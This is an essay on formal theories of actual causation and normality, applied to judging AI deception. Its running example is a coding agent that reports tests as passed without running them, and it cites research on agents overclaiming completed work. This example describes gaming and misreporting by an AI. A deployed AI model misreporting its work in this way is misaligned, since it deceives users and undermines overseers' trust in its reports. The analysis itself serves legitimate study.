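# Statistical and prescriptive norms in causal judgments of AI deception

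## Causal models, actual causes and a definition of deception

Actual causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about. "This lightning strike caused that forest fire" is a claim of actual causation, while "lightning causes fires" is a claim about a general tendency. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define the relation, partly because verdicts about responsibility depend on it. Much of the formal work since the early 2000s uses equations to compute what would have happened if some event had gone differently. Several theories also discount or exclude abnormal alternatives to the actual course of events.

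"Normal" can refer to a statistical norm, which rests on how often something happens in a stated class of cases, or to a prescriptive norm, which rests on a rule about what ought to happen. People easily switch between the two senses, and Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, suggest that each norm often serves as a rough substitute for the other. The substitution can fail for AI systems, because a language model may regularly do things forbidden by its developer's specification, the published document stating how the model should behave. Whether the model's conduct counts as the cause of some result can then depend on which norm we apply. This matters for deception, because deceiving someone involves causing something.

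Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software for a user, changes some code and reports that the code passed its tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. The agent never ran the tests. The user could open a log of everything the agent did, but doesn't, believes the report, and merges the change into the shared code. Was the merge caused by the report, by the user's failure to open the log, or by both?

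### Variables, equations and worlds

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that describe how their values depend on one another. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the values of the endogenous variables, ultimately from the exogenous ones. The standard example in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) is a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns; otherwise each is 0. If either source of fire is enough, the equation is F = max(L, M), which equals 1 if L or M does. If the wood is so wet that it needs both, the equation is F = min(L, M). An exogenous variable represents whatever makes the lightning strike and the arsonist act. A context is a particular setting of the exogenous variables.

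The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The values on the right determine the value on the left, but not the reverse. For example, a fire that starts from a campfire does not make it true that someone dropped a match. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match. If we intervene to set M to 0, the forest still burns under F = max(L, M) but not under F = min(L, M).

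Defining causes with a model that already contains causal information seems circular. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations describe the results of all possible interventions, regardless of what actually happened. Nobody could work out from F = max(L, M) alone whether lightning or arson caused a fire, or whether there was a fire.

A world assigns a value to every endogenous variable, such as L = 1, M = 0, F = 1. It need not satisfy the equations. For example, L = 1, M = 1, F = 0 is a world in which lightning does not lead to fire as it usually does. In models without feedback loops, the only kind considered from here on, exactly one world satisfies the equations in each context, and it is called the actual world.

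Once a modeler has chosen the variables, the facts determine the equations, since one could in principle test them by intervening, but the facts do not determine the choice of variables in the same way. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine several experts explaining a serious traffic accident. An engineer cites the road design, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. All four answers are reasonable, but road design cannot count as a cause in a model that has no variable for it. What counts as an actual cause is therefore always relative to a model, and someone who disputes a causal judgment may start by disputing the model.

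### The but-for test and two ways it fails

The most familiar test of causation is whether the outcome would have occurred but for the event. Hume gave a version of it in 1748, and courts use it in injury cases. The test is easy to run in a structural causal model. We change the event by an intervention, let the equations determine everything else, and check whether the outcome still occurs.

The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, where two events each suffice for the outcome. Suppose lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match in the forest where either is enough to start the fire. The forest would still burn if only one of them happened, so neither passes the test. The test therefore wrongly implies that the fire has no cause.

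Preemption, in which one event causes the outcome and so prevents another from causing it, is harder to deal with. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw also fails the but-for test. But her rock hit the bottle, so any acceptable theory has to count her throw, and not his, as a cause.

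### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Their definition tests for but-for dependence in altered versions of the situation as well as the actual one, and strictly limits which alterations count. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, both happened (AC1). Second, the situation can be altered so that changing the event removes the outcome, and the outcome disappears because of the change in the event rather than the alteration (AC2). Third, the event contains no unnecessary parts (AC3).

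Stated exactly, let X = x be the candidate cause, where X may be one variable or several, and let φ be the outcome. In a model M and a context u:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the actual world.
- **AC2.** The endogenous variables divide into two sets, Z and W, with X inside Z, and there are values x′ for X and w for W such that (a) setting X to x′ and W to w makes φ false, and (b) with X at x, φ stays true when one sets any subset of W to its values in w and any subset of Z to its actual values.
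- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Z contains the variables on the causal path from X to the outcome, and W contains those not on it. Without AC3, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire whenever dropping a match did.

AC2(a) handles the overdetermined fire. To show that the lightning is a cause, we put M in W and set M to 0. The forest then burns if and only if lightning strikes. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, the match is also a cause.

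The bottle example requires both AC2(b) and a better model. If the only variables are Suzy's throw ST, Billy's throw BT and the shattering BS, with BS = max(ST, BT), the equations are the same as in the fire example and both throws count as causes. So Halpern and Pearl add a variable SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it intact, with SH = ST, BH = min(BT, 1 − SH) and BS = max(SH, BH). To test Suzy's throw, we set BT to 0, and the bottle shatters exactly when she throws. To test Billy's, we set ST to 0. But AC2(b) lets us hold BH at its actual value, which is 0 because his rock never hit an intact bottle, and then the bottle survives even though he throws. The condition therefore fails, and Billy's throw is not a cause. The general lesson in the 2011 paper is that a model can distinguish a preempting cause from a preempted one only if it has a variable whose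 value depends on which of them produced the effect.

The clause about any subset of W dates from the 2005 revision. Hopkins and Pearl had described a prisoner who dies if A loads a gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the actual case, A loads, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots. Under the 2001 wording, A's loading counts as a cause of death because the definition allows the contingency where B shoots and C does not. The revised clause rules this out because, if C is set to 0 and B keeps its actual value, the prisoner lives although A loaded.

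Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further and allowed W to take only its actual values. Suzy's throw is still a cause, as holding BH at 0 and removing her throw shows, and the awkward AC2(b) becomes unnecessary. The drawback is that in the overdetermined fire, the lightning and the match together form a cause, but each is only part of one. Halpern does not claim to have proved any version correct, since he thinks the most one can show for a definition is that it is useful. He does prove that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions.

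A witness is the altered world that shows an event to be a cause. In it, the event has changed and the outcome no longer occurs. (Halpern's 2015 paper uses the word for the settings that produce this world.) For the lightning in the overdetermined fire, the witness is L = 0, M = 0, F = 0. Theories that rank worlds by normality apply that ranking to witnesses.

### Deception in a causal game

Structural causal games extend these models to agents that choose. Besides chance variables, which behave as before, a game has decision variables, whose values depend on the agents' policies, and utility variables, which record what each agent gains. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli used such games to define deception in their 2023 paper *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*,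 restate the definition, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are defined here by behavior. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Informally, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if, were another action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, that action would be just as good for the agent. Someone who burns down his garage for the insurance money would not bother if the money were coming anyway, so he intends the payout. He does not intend the destruction of his neighbor's car, even if he foresaw it. The formal test compares the agent's conduct with a reference policy, an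 alternative way of acting, and what counts as intended depends heavily on which policy is chosen.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before choosing whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak S. S gains 2 if T does not attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In the equilibrium they examine, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending, whereas retreating would lead T to attack and leave S with 1. T does well to hold off when S defends, because S is strong nine times in ten.

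In the tenth case S deceives T. T holds off, as it would if it had observed that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S intends T to hold off, because a weak S would rather retreat and collect 3 if T were certain to hold off regardless. S also does not believe that it is strong, though the definition reaches this result in a slightly odd way. S defends whatever its type, so its behavior does not depend on whether it is strong, and on the behavioral test that is enough for not believing it. The third clause therefore does not require S to believe that φ is false, and an agent with no view on φ can satisfy it.

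The first clause of the definition involves actual causation. Ward and colleagues show that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An outside judge has to determine whether the decision was an actual cause in a model of what really happened, and the answer can differ if the agent was mistaken about its situation.

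Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, define deception by its effects rather than by intention. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief inconsistent with the signaler's own, acts rationally on it, and thereby gives the signaler an actual or potential benefit. They chose this definition because one can test for effects without settling whether a model has intentions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a case that favors requiring intention. A program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit to it. A quarter of the time the result looks like deceit, but the program never selects a denial for its effect on anybody. *AI Deception* would not count one lucky falsehood as deception either, because it looks for a recurring pattern that tracks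 the signaler's advantage. The dispute matters less for causation than it may seem, because both definitions require the agent's output to have caused what the person did.

### The agent that never ran the tests

The coding case needs three endogenous variables.

- R is 1 if the agent reports that the tests passed, and 0 if it says that it did not run them.
- C is 1 if the user opens the log, and 0 if not.
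- B is 1 if the user merges the code in the false belief that the tests passed, and 0 otherwise.

The equation is B = R × (1 − C). The exogenous variables fix R and C, and the actual values are R = 1, C = 0 and B = 1. The agent never ran the tests, but the model has no variable for this because it is a fixed background fact.

This model already contains some implicit choices. B joins the user's belief and decision in a single variable, so a cause of B = 1 is a cause of a merge made under a false belief, which is what the first two clauses of the deception definition are about. B = 0 is compatible with a merge, because a user who knows that nobody ran the tests may merge anyway. The equation also assumes that a user who opens the log understands it. Halpern and Hitchcock require the variables in a model to be logically independent. R and B meet this condition because a user could misread an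 honest report and still merge under the false belief. That case, R = 0, C = 0, B = 1, violates the equation but is conceivable.

Four worlds obey the equation.

| R, C, B | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | The agent misreports, and the user leaves the log closed and merges in the false belief | Actual world |
| 0, 0, 0 | The agent admits that it ran no tests, and the user leaves the log closed | Witness for R = 1 |
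| 1, 1, 0 | The agent misreports, and the user opens the log and finds out | Witness for C = 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | The agent admits that it ran no tests, and the user opens the log as well | Witness for neither |

The agent's report is an actual cause of the merge. R = 1 and B = 1 are both true, so AC1 holds. Setting R to 0 without intervening on C makes B equal 0 × 1 = 0, so AC2(a) holds with W empty. AC2(b) then holds automatically, and AC3 holds because R is a single variable. The witness is (R = 0, C = 0, B = 0).

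The user did not open the log, so C = 0. Setting C to 1 while R stays at 1 gives B = 1 × 0 = 0, so not opening the log is also an actual cause, with the witness (R = 1, C = 1, B = 0). Both events pass the but-for test, so by Halpern's result they are causes under all three versions of the definition. The two events together are not a further cause, because AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts.

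The world in the table's last row does not show that either candidate is a cause. Using it for R = 1 requires setting C to 1 as the contingency, but with the log open, B is 0 even if the agent misreports, so AC2(b) fails. It fails in the same way for C = 0.

The equal standing of the two events looks worse after a small change to the story. Suppose the project's web page has a badge that also wrongly shows that the tests passed, and the user would have believed either the badge or the agent. With G = 1 for the badge, the equation becomes B = max(R, G) × (1 − C), and the merge would happen even without the agent's report. The 2001 and 2005 versions still count the report as a cause, because the merge depends on it in the contingency where the badge is absent. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the report and the badge are a cause together, and the report is only part of it. The user's failure to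 open the log is still a but-for cause, and so a full cause in every version. Under the 2015 version, the false report therefore has a weaker claim to be a cause than the user's act of trusting it.

Colleagues' omissions, like the user's, can count as causes. If a colleague had opened the log and spoken up, no one would have merged while holding the false belief. If the model includes a variable for each colleague who could have done so, each one's silence is an actual cause on the same terms as the agent's report.

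The same problem arises in an older example. A homeowner goes on vacation, the weather is hot, the neighbor does not water the flowers, and they die. Halpern and Hitchcock write the equation as D = H × (1 − W), where D is the death of the flowers, H is hot weather and W is watering. It has the same form as the coding equation. Philosophers who accept this equation still disagree about whether the neighbor's omission was a cause. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that it caused anything, while David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that it was a genuine cause. A definition that uses only the equations cannot express this disagreement, because it has to give the heat and the neighbor the same standing. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a normality ordering, which ranks worlds by how normal they are. In the coding case, that ranking would have to settle whether "the user did not check" may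 have the same standing as "the agent misreported", which the equation leaves open.

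## How graded causation ranks possible worlds by normality

The dispute over the neighbor and the flowers is an example of what Halpern and Hitchcock call the problem of isomorphism. People can judge causes differently in two situations whose equations have the same form, so a definition of causation that uses only the equations will disagree with most people about one of them.

### Bogus prevention

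In one of their examples, an assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind at the last minute and leaves it out of the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote, which would have neutralized the poison if there had been any. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival.

Let N be 1 if the assassin leaves the poison out, A be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. Then V = max(N, A), the same form as the equation for the overdetermined fire, F = max(L, M). Under the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which Halpern and Hitchcock build on, both sources of that fire are causes, so the antidote must also be a cause of the survival. In the contingency where the poison goes in, the victim lives if and only if the antidote goes in too.

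A richer model avoids this result without appealing to normality. Let Q be 1 if the antidote neutralizes poison, so that Q = min(1 − N, A) and V = max(N, Q). Under AC2(b), we can now hold Q at its actual value of 0. With the poison in the cup and Q held at 0, the victim dies despite the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock mention this solution in a footnote and call it "arguably preferable". Bogus prevention alone therefore gives only a weak reason to bring in normality. The flowers case gives a better reason, because philosophers disagree about it while accepting the same variables and the same equation.

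### From typical values to a ranking of worlds

An extended causal model is a structural causal model with a normality ordering, written ⪰, on its worlds. s ⪰ s′ means world s is at least as normal as world s′. If s ⪰ s′ but not s′ ⪰ s, then s is strictly more normal, written s ≻ s′. If both hold, the worlds are equally normal, written s ≡ s′.

Halpern and Hitchcock require only that the ordering be a partial preorder, meaning that every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. The ordering can leave some pairs of worlds incomparable, with neither at least as normal as the other. Calling two worlds incomparable means declining to rank them, rather than judging them equally normal.

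To build such an ordering, they start with single variables. They use "typical" and "default" for the values of variables and "normal" for whole worlds. Their guideline compares two worlds variable by variable:

- If at least one variable has a more typical value in s than in s′, and none has a less typical value, then s ≻ s′.
- If some variable has a more typical value in s and another has a more typical value in s′, the two worlds are incomparable, unless there is a particular reason to weigh one departure against the other.

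They also assume that variables typically obey their equations, so whatever follows from typical values is also typical. For example, if the assassin adds the poison and the bodyguard adds no antidote, the victim's death does not make the world any less normal, because it follows from the equation for death. When two worlds both obey the equations, which is more normal usually depends only on the variables whose values come from outside the model.

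### Admitting witnesses and grading causes

The ordering has two uses. One is in the normality condition, which adds to AC2(a) the requirement that a witness be at least as normal as the actual world. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional that led to it and leave the routine parts alone.

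In the bogus prevention case, the actual world is N = 1, A = 1, V = 1. The only witness for the antidote is N = 0, A = 0, V = 0, where the assassin uses the poison and the bodyguard adds nothing. If people typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee, N has its more typical value in the actual world and A has its more typical value in the witness. The two worlds are therefore incomparable. Because the witness is not at least as normal as the actual world, the condition excludes it, and the antidote is not a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) treats the case the same way.

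The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is not a cause of the survival either. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive. Some readers objected that assassins typically poison people. Halpern and Hitchcock replied that poisoning is morally wrong and also unusual from the victim's perspective. Their reply relies on both a prescriptive norm and a statistical norm. The statistical norm depends on the choice of reference class, since poison is rarer in cups of coffee generally than in cups an assassin has had access to.

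Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to grade the causes that remain. A witness for a cause is a best witness if no other witness for that cause is strictly more normal. They expect people to be more willing to call an event a cause when its best witness is more normal than the best witnesses for competing causes. This is meant to explain why people asked for the cause of something usually name one event, although several events meet the definition. Halpern and Hitchcock apply this idea to an experiment about a professor and an assistant who both take pens from an office.

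The normality condition can distinguish a cause from a background condition without grading, as when a match starts a fire in ordinary air. The fire needs both the match and oxygen, but a world with the match and no oxygen is less normal than the actual world, so the oxygen has no admissible witness and remains a background condition. If the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the ranking changes, and the oxygen can count as a cause.

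Grading matters when several events meet the condition. Suppose Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Lawyers treat Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he was malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that people are typically not careless, negligent or malicious, and they rank departures from this by how guilty the person's state of mind is. Bob's failure to notice the gasoline is the least atypical, Anne's negligence is more atypical, and malice is the most atypical.

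The witness for each person's fault removes that fault and leaves the other person's in place. If Bob was careless, his fault is milder than Anne's negligence, so Anne's witness is more normal and her negligence is the better cause. If Bob was malicious, his witness is more normal and his malice is the better cause. Anne's grade therefore differs between the two cases, although she did the same thing in both. The model does not fully reproduce the legal verdict. When Bob was malicious, Anne's witness is still more normal than the actual world, so her negligence remains a cause of lower grade, whereas the law would not treat it as a cause at all.

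A similar comparison explains why causes seem to weaken along a chain. In *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877, a lit match on a ship ignited some rum, the ship burned, the insurer lost a great deal of money, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The court held that the negligent lighting of the match did not cause his death. A witness showing that the death depended on the match must include the rum, the other flammable material, the insurance policy and the executive's instability, all of which Halpern and Hitchcock treat as atypical. A witness for the insurer's loss needs only the instability, so the loss has a much more normal best witness and a higher grade. The grade falls with the number of unusual circumstances the chain requires, and extra links lower it only if they add such circumstances.

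### Two difficulties for the normality condition

It is hard to assign a default value to some variables. Suppose that two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. One adds an antidote to the drink, and only then does the other add poison. The victim lives. Many people judge that the antidote did not cause the survival, because adding it brought on the danger. If A is 1 when the antidote goes in, P is 1 when the poison goes in, and V is 1 when the victim lives, the equations are P = A and V = max(A, 1 − P). The witness keeps the poison and removes the antidote. If the typical value of both A and P is 0, this witness is more normal than the actual world, so the antidote counts as a cause, contrary to what many people judge.

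Halpern and Hitchcock reply that P depends on A, so we should rank the ways P could depend on A by how typical they are. It is most typical for the second bodyguard never to add poison, less typical for him to add it only after the antidote, and least typical for him to add it regardless. The witness contains poison without antidote, which is possible only if he adds poison regardless. The witness is therefore less typical than the actual world in how P depends on A, but more typical in lacking the antidote, so the two worlds are incomparable and the witness is excluded. This ranking is reasonable, but they adopted it after a more obvious one gave the verdict they wanted to avoid. The example is better evidence that the framework is flexible than that it can predict people's judgments.

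Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, raise a more serious objection. Suppose you throw a ten-sided die and win a car if it lands on 1. Otherwise you throw it a hundred more times and win only if every throw lands above 1. Your first throw is a 1, and you win. The first throw clearly caused you to win, since you would almost certainly have lost without it. The chance of a hundred throws without a 1 is less than three in a hundred thousand. But any witness must contain a 1 among the later throws, and each world of that kind is individually too abnormal to meet the normality condition. The condition therefore excludes every way of losing, although one of them would almost certainly have happened.

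They also point out that the condition prevents any typical event from being a cause. Suppose the first throw wins the car if it lands anywhere from 1 to 6. Winning on that throw is then typical, with a probability of 0.6, so a world where it fails is less normal than the actual one, and the throw has no admissible witness. Beckers and Vennekens find this result "quite radical" and replace the ranking with probabilities. They multiply the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the event by the probability that the event does not happen. The first throw has a causal strength of about 0.9 in the original contest and 0.4 in the easier one.

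Their dice examples concern frequency alone, but the same point applies to rules. Under a strict condition, if we set the default by how often an agent does something, a bad habit can stop the agent's act from counting as a cause. If we use probabilities instead, the habit makes the act a weaker cause, but still a cause.

### Four views of the wilting flowers

In the flowers case, where D = H × (1 − W), the actual world is (1, 0, 1), written in the order H, W, D. The witness for the heat is (0, 0, 0), where the weather is cool and nobody waters. The witness for the neighbor's omission is (1, 1, 0), where it is hot and the neighbor waters.

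Some philosophers hold that omissions are never causes, and others hold that they are genuine causes. Halpern and Hitchcock also consider two intermediate views. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary causal status, while Sarah McGrath holds that an omission's status depends on whether the person was supposed to act. Each view corresponds to a different ranking of the same three worlds.

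| View of omissions | Normality ordering | Verdict on the heat | Verdict on the neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | Cause | Not a cause |
| Secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Cause | Cause of a lower grade |
| Genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | As above, but with little or no gap between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | Cause | Cause of nearly or exactly the same grade |
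| Depends on duty (McGrath) | (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) only if the neighbor had a duty or was expected to water | Cause | Cause only if the neighbor was supposed to water |

The ordering in the top row results from treating absences as always more typical than positive events, so 0 is the default for both H and W. The weakness of this approach is that we cannot always tell an absence from an event. If an action hero survives a gas attack by holding her breath, it is unclear whether she did something or merely refrained from breathing. Lewis and Schaffer's view has a different problem, because it counts every neighbor who did not water the flowers as a cause, including those nobody had asked to.

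McGrath's view distinguishes a neighbor who had promised to water the flowers from the others. Watering is typical for her, and the world where she does it is more normal than the actual one. Under the guideline, the witness for the heat and the witness for the omission are incomparable, because the first has the more typical weather and the second has the more typical neighbor. The heat and the broken promise are both causes, but the ordering does not rank one above the other unless we add a judgment about whether a heat wave or a broken promise is the greater departure from normal.

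In the coding equation, B = R × (1 − C), the false report (R) corresponds to the heat, opening the log (C) to watering, and the mistaken merge (B) to the flowers' death. The report is therefore a cause only if the world where the agent admits that it ran no tests, (R, C, B) = (0, 0, 0), is at least as normal as the actual world, (1, 0, 1). The user's failure to open the log is a cause only if (1, 1, 0) is at least as normal as the actual world. All four rows of the table have a counterpart here, and people who favor different rows can agree on everything the equation describes.

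They can agree because the ordering does not affect which counterfactuals are true. In every row, the flowers would have lived if the neighbor had watered them. In the coding case, the user would not have merged while holding the false belief if she had opened the log, however unusual it is for users to do so. In the theories of Peter Menzies and Franz Huber, by contrast, normality helps determine which counterfactuals are true. Halpern and Hitchcock prefer to have the equations describe objective dependencies and the ordering represent the norms and context that also influence judgments of actual causation.

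### Ranking worlds by number, and building the ranking from tables

Halpern and Hitchcock's paper, which first appeared online in 2014, revised an earlier proposal. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gave each world a rank, either a natural number or infinity, with higher ranks for less likely worlds. A witness counted only if its rank was no higher than the actual world's. Halpern had considered requiring a strictly lower rank, but this fails when a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. If every pattern of votes is equally normal, no witness is strictly more normal than the actual world, so no voter counts as a cause of the victory.

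The comparison with the actual world was the important step because the final 2005 definition had let a modeler dismiss some contingencies as too farfetched, and Halpern showed that no fixed list of them could work. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, doctor 1 is supposed to treat a patient named Billy, and nobody treats him. We want to say that doctor 1's omission caused Billy to stay sick and that the other 99 doctors' omissions did not. If we dismiss as farfetched the possibility that doctor 2 treats Billy, doctor 2's omission will not be a cause even when Billy is doctor 2's patient. If we accept it, doctor 2's omission is a cause even when Billy is doctor 1's patient.

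Ranking worlds by normality separates the doctor assigned to Billy from the others. A world where the assigned doctor treats him has rank 1, a world where nobody treats him has rank 2, and a world where another doctor treats him has rank 3. The actual world has rank 2, so the witness where the assigned doctor treats him is admissible and the witnesses where other doctors treat him are not. The colleagues who might have opened the coding agent's log are in the position of the other 99 doctors, except any colleague the project had assigned to review the change.

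Because numerical ranks can always be compared, bogus prevention is harder to handle. Halpern suggested rank 0 for coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 for coffee with only one of them, and rank 2 for coffee with both. He concluded that the antidote was not a cause because the world with the poison is less normal than the actual one. But under this ranking, the actual world, with only the antidote, and the witness, with only the poison, both have rank 1, so the witness is admissible and the antidote is a cause. The intended verdict requires giving the poison a higher rank than the antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock found such a ranking less natural than declaring the two worlds incomparable, and they count being able to do so as an advantage of their account.

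A normality ordering over five variables with two values each must rank 32 worlds, and there are roughly 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to do this without ties. Nobody could remember such a ranking world by world, so a theory of how people judge causes needs a shorter way to represent it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, adapt a method from Bayesian networks, which store a probability distribution as one small table for each variable. Each table gives the probabilities of its variable's values, given the values of the variables that directly influence it. In their version, the entries are levels of plausibility instead of probabilities. These levels need not be numbers, and some may be incomparable. Each world gets one entry from every table, and comparing these entries gives the ranking of worlds.

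Two default rules let a modeler order the worlds without ranking each one by hand. Under Normal Causality, a variable typically satisfies its equation, and all departures from the equation are equally atypical. Under Minimality, plausibility levels for different variables are incomparable unless stated otherwise. In the forest example, where either source of fire is enough, the modeler needs to write down only the equation and the judgments that lightning typically does not strike and that arsonists typically do not drop matches. With the default rules, these determine the ordering of all eight worlds.

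In this ordering, a fire started by lightning alone and a fire started by arson alone are incomparable. A modeler who wants to compare them can add that arson is more atypical than lightning, and that the absence of arson is more typical than the absence of lightning. The world where only lightning strikes is then more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock remark that this judgment might reflect that arson is illegal and immoral, rather than how often it occurs.

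Their example is a lawyer who wants to convict someone of arson. She would find it hard to defend a ranking of entire worlds, but she can argue that nobody could have foreseen the lightning and that a statute forbade lighting fires at that time of year. In the coding case, the default rules determine everything except the typical values of R and C, because those two variables are set outside the model. A dispute about the normality ordering is therefore about whether the agent's default is to misreport and whether the user's default is to leave the log closed.

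### What "normal" covers

Halpern and Hitchcock use "normal" to cover both frequency and conformity with moral rules, laws and the policies of institutions, such as a company's requirement that employees bring a doctor's note when they miss work. It also covers proper functioning. A misfiring engine is abnormal in this sense because it does not work as engines are supposed to, though it has done nothing morally wrong. They also take "typical" to mean more than "frequent", because we regard a typical feature of birds, such as flying, as characteristic of birds.

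Halpern and Hitchcock use a single ordering for both statistical and prescriptive normality. They conjecture that the two senses affect causal judgments in roughly similar ways, so they leave the word "deliberately ambiguous". They acknowledge that confusing the two can do harm. Less than a century ago, for example, schools often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands, as though being in the minority were a fault. Beckers and Vennekens object to the single ordering and keep the two senses separate. In their system, an event has a probability for how often it happens and can also have another for how often it ought to happen.

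In this framework, though, a rule can set a default only if we can tell whether someone broke it without first deciding what caused the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock give "don't cause problems" as a rule that fails this test, because applying it requires a causal judgment. A rule against an agent deceiving its users fails in the same way if deceiving someone includes causing their decision. A rule against an agent reporting tests as passed when it never ran them avoids this circularity, so it can set a default.

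Beyond this, they do not say which norm should govern. They regard it as an open experimental question which norms influence people's causal judgments, and an open philosophical question which norms should. They also leave open whether "typical" should mean typical of an individual or of the individual's group. They do think that people can give reasons for and against a choice of defaults, as opposing lawyers would.

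The philosopher Jonathan Livengood posed a version of the flowers case to Halpern and Hitchcock. In it, frequency and obligation conflict: the homeowner has asked the neighbor to water the flowers, but everyone knows she is unreliable, so nobody expects her to do it. If her unreliability makes the omission less of a cause, it might seem that people can escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock guess that the neighbor may be just as blameworthy morally, but that people will see her omission as less of a cause because they will assign some of the responsibility to the homeowner for relying on her. They say that finding the right normality ordering for such a case would take both experiments and normative argument.

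## Defaults taken from how a model usually behaves

One way to find a default for the coding agent's report, R, is to see what agents in its position usually report. If they usually admit that they ran no tests, the default is 0, and the false report departs from it. If they usually claim that the tests passed, the default is 1. Halpern and Hitchcock take "normal" in its statistical sense to mean the mode, the mean, or something close to these. R has only two values, so its statistical default is whichever value occurs in more than half of the cases.

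A default taken from how a model usually behaves depends on which cases we count. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a default as an assumption we make when we have no further information. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we assume that Tweety flies, and if we then hear that Tweety is a penguin, we drop the assumption. We have moved from one reference class, the set of cases we count, to a narrower one with a different usual behavior.

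### What one could count

In the example of the neighbor and the flowers, the obvious record to use is the neighbor's own past conduct. A language model has several records, which can conflict.

The earliest source of a default is the text that a model learns to predict in pretraining, the first stage of training. People wrote most of this text. In *AI Deception*, Chen and colleagues name imitation of such data as one source of deceptive behavior. A default drawn from this text would be the rate at which human programmers claim to have run tests that they didn't run. That rate would be hard to measure, because people's messages rarely come with a log of what they did. It would also describe programmers, and the agent may be more or less honest than they are.

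After pretraining, developers set the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. One could count how many high-scoring attempts ended in a false report, but the count need not match what the model does later. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) offers two explanations of why coding agents claim to have finished work that they haven't. The graders may be unable to tell a convincing summary from finished work and so reward false reports, in which case many high-scoring attempts contain them. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported. Training then never distinguished finishing the work from claiming to have finished it, and the difference appears only in use, when tasks are harder to finish. In that case, a count over training attempts would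 show no false reports, even for a model that often misreports to its users.

Testers can also sample a finished model's outputs by giving it the same tasks many times. They can repeat and publish these tests, but by choosing the tasks they also choose the reference class. Deployment logs, which record what a model did for its users, contain the mix of tasks that people actually bring. But developers hold most of these logs, and outsiders have only what users or companies release.

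Finally, one could count over other models. That amounts to asking how neighbors behave in general instead of how this neighbor behaves.

### Typical for the agent and typical for its population

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, distinguish two statistical norms that earlier writers on causal judgment had conflated. An agent-level norm is what a particular agent usually does in a kind of situation, and a population-level norm is what people in that situation usually do. Their example is an imaginary university where 90% of the philosophy professors almost never smoke during breaks in their seminars and the other 10% almost always do. When one of the smokers, Professor Madeup, lights a cigarette during a break, she does something typical for her but atypical for the professors. They then tested experimentally which norm affects people's causal judgments.

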